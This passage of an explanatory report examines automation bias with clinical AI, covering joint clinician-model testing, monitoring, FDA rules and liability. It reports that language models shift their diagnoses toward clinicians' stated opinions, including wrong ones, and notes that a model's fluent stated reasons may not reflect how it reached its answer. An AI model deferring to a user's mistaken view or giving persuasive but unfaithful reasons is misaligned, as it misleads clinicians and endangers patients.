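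Real clinicians' input had a similar effect. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opinions that clinicians had recorded in the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, the proportion of its answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. No clinician acted on the model's answers in any of these experiments, so they don't show how many wrong decisions clinicians would make as a result.

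### Why the model and user need a joint test

In the formula for team accuracy, a is the system's accuracy, and a developer can measure it without any users. For a language model that responds to the clinician's opinion, a has to be split:

**a = c × a1 + (1 − c) × a2**

Here, c is the share of cases in which the clinician's first idea is right, a1 is the model's accuracy after it receives a right idea, and a2 is its accuracy after it receives a wrong one.

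Suppose the model is right in 75% of cases by itself, 95% after a clinician gives it a right idea and 70% after a wrong one. These changes are close to the averages that Lopez and colleagues found. If the clinician's first idea is right 80% of the time, the model's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 90%. If it is right 40% of the time, the model's accuracy is 80%. Testing the model alone would give 75% for both clinicians.

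For both clinicians, the model's advice seems better than it was in the standalone test, but the whole improvement comes from cases in which they already had the right answer. When they start with a wrong idea and need help, the model is right 70% of the time instead of 75%, assuming that those cases are no harder than the rest. Neither the standalone score nor the overall accuracy in use would show this, so a test has to record what the clinician first thought, what they told the model, what it answered and what they finally decided.

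### What survives of validation and training

No developer can test every question a clinician might ask. A tool that only drafts discharge summaries can still be tested much like older software, provided the test covers the finished product, including its instructions, document search and screen.

Running each case once is not enough. If a dangerous recommendation appears in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, while 20 runs have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of revealing it at least once. More runs can't replace more cases, because they don't show how the model answers for other patients.

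Developers should also vary the user's input, as Lopez and colleagues did. Running each of 60 cases 20 times under each of three conditions (the user gives no opinion, a right one or a wrong one) produces 3,600 answers. A computer can generate them quickly, but someone has to grade them. Clinicians still have to try the tool afterwards, because simulated input can't show what they would ask next or which answers they would believe.

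Of the kinds of training described earlier, practice on a product's typical mistakes loses the most value with language models, because the mistakes vary between runs as well as between versions. It makes more sense to teach clinicians habits that should stay useful across versions, such as asking for the model's opinion before giving their own.

Clinicians can also make a habit of telling the model when they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues found that explicit signals of the clinician's uncertainty restored the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost to misleading input, and kept the benefit of expert input. This is promising, but the signals were simulated. Clinicians who are confident but wrong have the most need to express doubt and are the least likely to do so.

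Override rates, one of the simplest signals for monitoring clinicians, have no clear meaning when a physician can adopt one of a model's five suggestions, reword another and ask a follow-up question. Seeded cases are also harder to arrange. A radiology department can store a scan with the software's original mistake, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the clinician types, so a stored answer may not fit the question. Reviewers can still sample whole conversations and compare them with the clinician's final decision, but this takes longer than counting overrides.

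### Monitoring shared capabilities

Kellogg and colleagues think that monitoring also relies on a premise that doesn't fit general language models. A conventional model learns one task from a defined group of patients, so hospitals expect it to get worse as their patients come to differ from that group. A general language model wasn't trained on such a group, and its performance varies with the prompt, the age of its knowledge and the setting, in ways that are hard to predict. Checking every use separately would also become impractical as hospitals find more uses.

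One proposal, capability-based monitoring, groups the uses of a language model by the ability they share, such as summarising, extracting information, translating or answering clinical questions. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital combines reports of omissions from all three tools, it finds that they occur when the input is too long. It can then fix all three by shortening the input.

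A control chart like the one for overrides shows why pooling helps. Suppose reviewers check 500 outputs a month from each of three tools, and 1% normally omit something important. Twelve omissions in a month would put one tool above its upper limit of about 2.3%. If a model update raises the monthly number from five to nine in every tool, none of the individual charts would signal a change. But the pooled rate would be 27 omissions in 1,500 outputs, or 1.8%, just above the combined limit.

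Pooling can also hide a problem. If only the discharge tool worsens, to 12 omissions, its own chart gives a signal but the combined total of 22 does not. A hospital therefore needs to monitor each tool separately as well as the combined total. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

To keep the work affordable, they suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and that people review those it flags. They warn that the second model needs validation too. If both models overlook the same omission, nobody will review that output, so the hospital should also have people check a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

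Capability-based monitoring would be good at detecting faults that several tools share, including rare ones. It would not measure whether users catch those faults, because checking is not an ability of the model and varies between uses. The same omission rate could therefore be nearly harmless in one tool and dangerous in another. A doctor using a tool to draft a note from a consultation may remember what the patient said and notice that an allergy is missing, but a patient reading discharge instructions at home has nothing to compare them with.

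Kellogg and colleagues include human oversight and the way people work with the model among the factors that affect performance. They recommend training, better interfaces and regular practice without AI. But an organisation has to measure those factors separately for each use, so grouping uses saves much less work than intended. Their framework is a proposal, illustrated with an imagined hospital, and it can't cover clinicians who write their own prompts without telling the organisation.

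### Tools that escape the device rules

US device law does not cover all of this software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a similar pattern or signal.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
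- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms does not meet the condition on images, and a symptom checker for patients does not qualify because its users are not professionals. A language model that answers a doctor's typed question could meet all four conditions.

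The FDA interprets these conditions in guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026. In the 2022 version, the agency treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it supported time-critical decisions. It based both limits partly on the risk of automation bias, which it expected to be stronger when users see a single answer or have to act quickly.

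The revision relaxes the limit on single answers. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, if it meets the other conditions. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, because the product may still legally be a device. Time-critical software remains outside the exemption, because a clinician who has to act at once can't review the reasons for the advice.

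The FDA now allows some software to give a single recommendation, a form of advice it had earlier linked to automation bias. There is a case for this, because adding inferior options just to avoid regulation would not help clinicians. But when the software is wrong, the clinician sees only the mistaken answer, with no alternative that might prompt them to reconsider.

Language models also make the condition on independent review harder to meet. A model can give fluent reasons for almost any answer, including one it took from the clinician's question. The clinician can check those reasons against the patient's record and published guidelines, but only with enough time and knowledge.

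Other products stay outside the rules because of how companies describe them. The FDA has a separate policy for low-risk wellness products, and The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status even when the technology stays the same. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to offer wellness recommendations and said that the feature needed no submission to the FDA. A general chatbot that nobody markets for medical use can also escape device regulation, even if doctors use it to diagnose patients. Device law does not require the manufacturers of these products to test clinicians and the AI working together or to report their failures, so any such checks fall to hospitals and clinicians.

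### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI in products that count as devices. On its page for the paper, the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts each function of a product by two kinds of risk. The first covers what the software does and how independently it does it, and has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is the severity of harm if someone relies on a wrong output.

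A long-term cardiovascular risk score, for example, doesn't tell a patient what to do, whereas advice to go to an emergency department does. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. The FDA also asks whether risk is higher when the user is a patient or a generalist, who may be less able than a specialist to recognise a wrong answer. That would fit the results of Dratsch and colleagues, in which the least experienced readers followed wrong suggestions most often. The scheme treats supervision as a reason to rate risk lower, but the same results show that supervision can be weak.

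Law firms differ on how much can be learned from the scheme about which products are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds no answer there. Wilson Sonsini agrees that the chart does not determine a product's status, but thinks it probably indicates where the FDA might use enforcement discretion. Arnold & Porter sees some overlap with the January guidance, particularly on whether the user knows enough to evaluate an output, but cautions that the two frameworks do not match exactly.

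The FDA is considering a two-stage approach to testing generative AI medical devices before sale, modelled on how doctors qualify. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares the first stage, benchmarking, to board exams and the second, clinical confirmation, to supervised practice. Benchmarks would test the finished product's safety, clinical proficiency and performance under varied conditions. Clinical confirmation could range from replaying old cases to running a prospective study, depending on the risk.

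According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA recognises that the human-AI team may sometimes be the right thing to evaluate. Several of the suggested methods could not do that. A shadow deployment, or silent trial, can measure the advice's accuracy but not whether clinicians would follow it. A product could pass its benchmarks and a shadow deployment before any clinician had used it to make a decision.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

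The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. The three suggested ways of monitoring are repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift.

A reasonable argument for this is that nobody can test every possible conversation in advance, and some failures will appear only in use. But as Wilson Sonsini describes them, the three methods focus on the product's performance. Reviewers who see the inputs and outputs would notice bad advice, but they would also need the treating clinician's decision to know whether the advice did any harm.

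Monitoring can also be too slow to make up for weak initial evidence. The radiology department in the earlier example needed nearly two years to detect that its radiologists were catching fewer of the AI's errors. If a vendor changed the model every few months, such a department would not finish measuring one version before the next replaced it. Faster checks, such as rerunning benchmarks, are possible after every update, but they don't measure how clinicians work with the model.

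Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. The agency has said before that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on that. She also criticises the paper for discussing how to test products without first explaining how manufacturers should specify what a product with variable answers should do. Without such a specification, it is hard to set a pass mark.

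### Comments and later steps

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise classify similar products differently. It also fears that sharp category boundaries would encourage companies to design around them instead of around the risks.

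The Chamber dislikes the term "competency" because it implies a general ability that the tests can't establish. It prefers to test specific tasks, such as gathering a history or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where the product is unreliable. This is sound advice for validation, since users need to know where to be careful. It works less well for tools that clinicians can ask anything, because clinicians will soon use them for untested tasks.

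The Chamber also argues that software for patients is not automatically riskier, because the risk depends on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This distinction is fair, but it holds only if the reviewer catches the mistakes, which a manufacturer would have to demonstrate.

Medical organisations have focused more on responsibility and oversight. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, and the American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk. On 13 October, the AMA also published a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that an AI system would need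 evidence to gain clinical authority and demonstrated performance to keep it.

The FDA had not turned the paper into policy by early November, when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop one. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

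Congress may act separately. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act for comment until 1 December. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal office for health information technology oversees, and would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Rolling review could bring corrections to patients sooner, but each version might be in use for less time, leaving hospitals with less data on how their clinicians respond to it.

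## Limits shared by the three mechanisms, and what redesign adds

Validation, training and monitoring can all leave the clinician's task unchanged. A radiologist can use software that did well in a reader study, complete a course on its errors and work in a department that tracks overrides, and still have to search every scan for the software's mistakes. Patients then depend on the radiologist staying alert through long runs of cases with no mistakes to catch.

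### The case against relying on vigilance

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to protect patients from AI errors, and suggest designing systems that make it more effective. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. They argue that this recommendation assumes clinicians who are already short of time and attention can reliably correct a complex system while caring for patients.

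The time checking takes also discourages vigilance. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and a proper check takes three minutes, a clinician who checks every case spends an average of two and a half hours per error. Hospitals often buy AI to save clinicians' time, and AHRQ points out that clinicians may review its output less carefully to achieve that saving.

An experiment with a failing system supports the argument. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

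The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI while it was working well, and worse than unaided participants once it was failing. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

### What clinicians do catch

But participants in the same experiment rejected more than half of the wrong suggestions in the last block, where following all the advice would have resulted in a score of zero. They also had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult. In practice, a clinician may have information that the system lacks, such as that a patient has just started a new drug or looks much sicker than the test results suggest. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks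 AI alone can beat clinicians who use it, but adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, looked for signs that physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments as their own. An automated analysis could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, because physicians who ignored the chatbot altogether, including its correct advice, would have produced similar notes.

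Laboratory studies can't settle the disagreement, because they may underestimate clinicians by depriving them of information or overestimate them by removing fatigue and interruptions. A better test would be to collect the system's errors in live care and compare clinicians who saw the advice with others who judged the same cases without it. Suppose clinicians without the advice got 140 of 200 such cases right. If those who saw it got 130 right, they would be a fairly good safeguard. If they got 70 right, the advice would have halved the number of correct decisions.

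The study should also record why clinicians overrode the system. If most correct overrides depended on information the system could not access, a better model using the same data would not replace the clinician; otherwise, it might. The study would need many sites. El Arab and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis, whose pooled results were very imprecise, also recommends multicentre trials under ordinary working conditions.

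Researchers would also have to define success. Schlicker and colleagues offer two criteria: the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the clinician alone. A safeguard must meet at least the second. The first matters most when a hospital could let the AI decide by itself.

### Ranking safety measures by strength

Device manufacturers already have a method for deciding how far to rely on users. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks safety measures in three levels. The manufacturer first tries to make the design safe, then adds protective measures, and uses information and training for the risk that remains. Measures lower on the list usually depend more on what the user notices, remembers and does.

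| Safety measure | Infusion pump | Software that marks lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | A connector that fits only the correct line | A model that makes fewer errors |
| Add protection | An automatic stop when the dose is too high | A second radiologist for high-risk scans |
| Inform and train | A warning in the manual | A course on the lesions the software tends to miss |

Training ranks lowest, but it is still worth having, and even a brief message can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias, although its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

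Validation and monitoring are not on the list because finding a problem does not reduce the risk until someone acts on it. Validation usually comes early enough for the manufacturer to change the design. Monitoring comes later, when a hospital can limit or stop its use of the system but usually has to wait for the manufacturer to redesign it. Even after a redesign, hospitals may be slow to adopt the new version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model four years after the Michigan study exposed its weakness.

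A highly ranked measure can still fail. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses the term "design inversion" for support that worsens the weakness it is meant to correct. For example, software that summarises a patient's case at a shift change may leave out the first doctor's doubts, so the next doctor treats a provisional diagnosis as settled. The concept is theoretical, but it is a good reason to test redesigned systems with users too.

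### Adding cues to the advice

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, propose building prompts for reflection into the interface instead of relying only on education. In one example, which they did not test, a screen that estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year asks the physician which other factors they had considered.

Qazi and colleagues tested a related idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone, or with the same recommendations and two cues. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating for each recommendation, as a number and a traffic light,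 averaged across three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the 14-point drop in physicians' scores that flawed advice caused in the team's earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and participants.

The gain would probably be much smaller in practice, where errors are rarer. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the same improvement would add 1.5 points overall, and a 1.7-point drop on cases with correct recommendations would cancel it.

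Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may share it and approve the wrong answer. The benchmark figure could also mislead. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that quoting 96% accuracy encouraged their participants to keep trusting a failing system. The nudge trial presented both cues together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure helped.

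The main drawbacks are that each recommendation requires running three more models and the physician has more to read. The trial used written cases, so the effect on real patients is unknown.

### Hiding advice that may be wrong

Another option is to show only the advice that is likely to help. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that when the system withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

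The written cases described people with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination. Each condition has its own treatment. Clinicians decided three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones from the other group, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers hid or would have hidden the prediction.

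| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they left out | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all of the increase in unneeded treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still visible may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Overall accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, but the increase in missed treatment was significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

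Familiarity with decision support might help. The share of needed treatments that clinicians left out rose by 2 percentage points among those who had used it before and by 13 among the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

The researchers knew the correct diagnoses when they chose what to hide. A real product would have to rely on signs of uncertainty, so it would show its confident mistakes and hide some good advice. If it hid only half of the wrong predictions, accuracy on those cases would be about 52% or 53%, little better than if it hid none. This study was also online, with no consequences for patients.

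### Explaining the advice

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians judge whether a recommendation is sound. In a 2023 experiment that also used written cases of respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. Some predictions came with images highlighting what had influenced the model, but these explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong predictions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

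An AI system's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Clinicians can inspect a simple scoring rule directly, but Greengrass observes that a language model's stated reasons are another output to check. Reading them takes time, and a fluent explanation may persuade a clinician to skip the check it was meant to support.

Greengrass draws on work by Zhang and colleagues to set a higher standard. Clinicians should be able to detect an error, correct it without disproportionate effort, and rely on other safeguards if they miss it. An explanation can help them detect the error, and correcting it may require an easy way to reject the advice. Relying on other safeguards requires that a wrong suggestion can't trigger treatment or rule out other diagnoses by itself.

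### Recording one's own judgement first

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice makes a clinician examine the case and gives them something to compare the advice with, but it did not improve overall accuracy when Schlicker and colleagues tested it. Half of their participants classified each heart sound before the AI's suggestion appeared. In the last block, when every suggestion was wrong, this half scored 52% and the other half 65%.

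Their first answers were about as accurate as before, so the fall came from abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement also dropped faster than their trust in the system. The 13-point gap may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and images in that block.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their first assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a grade, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave. Recording clinicians' first judgements reveals the AI's influence but does not stop them from deferring to it.

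This practice takes extra time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. It may have a long-term benefit if it preserves clinicians' skills, but a short experiment can't measure that. The closest test in live care is the MASAI trial, which delayed the AI's marks but not its risk score. Its results can't separate the effect of that delay from the effects of the rest of the workflow.

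### Changing the clinician's task

The remedies above still rely on the clinician to check the AI. A more thorough redesign has the AI check the clinician's work instead. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, participants worried about systems that need constant attention, such as chest X-ray software that highlights areas the clinician must then cross-check. They preferred AI that looks for errors in work a clinician has already done. The ScreenTrustCAD study tested a similar arrangement in live care, with the AI as a third reader. This can catch what a clinician missed without first exposing the clinician to wrong advice, but it saves less time than replacing a reader with AI.

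A hospital can also remove the clinician from some cases. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a product from its client Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, while people audit a sample. Nobody has to stay vigilant over thousands of normal scans, but if the software misses an abnormality, a person can catch it only if that scan is audited. If the software wrongly cleared five X-rays a week and auditors reread 5% of all cleared X-rays, they would find about one error a month. A hospital would therefore need strong evidence about the software's misses before adopting it.

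### Who should answer for the errors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Vaidya reports that provider groups, commenting on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, argued for shifting it back because the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Scale is another reason to shift it back. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* notes that one fault in an AI system can affect thousands of patients, and that most physicians have no training in recognising such faults.

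Developers usually state in a product's intended use that the AI assists, while the clinician verifies its output and decides. Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, calls this a crutch that lets them pass risk to users and keep their products in a lower-risk regulatory class. It argues that companies with enough evidence should claim that clinicians can rely on the output. Hardian sells product strategy advice, so it has an interest in bolder claims, but a company that made such a claim would find it harder to blame a clinician for believing it.

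Developers can also fairly argue that they do not control how hospitals use their products. Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, and scores in Leapfrog's prescribing tests seemed to depend more on how each hospital set up its software than on the vendor. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, accepts that hospitals must do some oversight, but argues that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works.

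The JAMA Summit report, summarised by Stanford Medicine (2025), calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility. Unless each party has specific duties, everyone could wait for someone else to act. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment* suggests a reasonable limit on the clinician's share. Effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds per alert, it is hard to blame the doctor alone for failing to notice that an alert is wrong.

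Liability can also affect the decision itself. In a hypothetical case from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the advice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

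Suppose such a doctor is right in 98 of 100 disagreements. Overriding the AI every time would spare 98 patients an unnecessary biopsy but delay two cancer diagnoses, with the AI's warning on record in both cases. Accepting its advice every time would cause 98 unnecessary biopsies, each of which the doctor could defend by pointing to the AI. A cautious doctor might therefore follow advice that is probably wrong, and training doctors to recognise AI errors would not remove that incentive.

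Making developers liable would give them a stronger reason to improve their designs, but it could also distort those designs. A company that feared claims over missed cancers might lower its alert threshold and send clinicians more false alarms. Liability rules would have to account for both kinds of error, or they could worsen the alert fatigue that makes clinicians ignore correct warnings.
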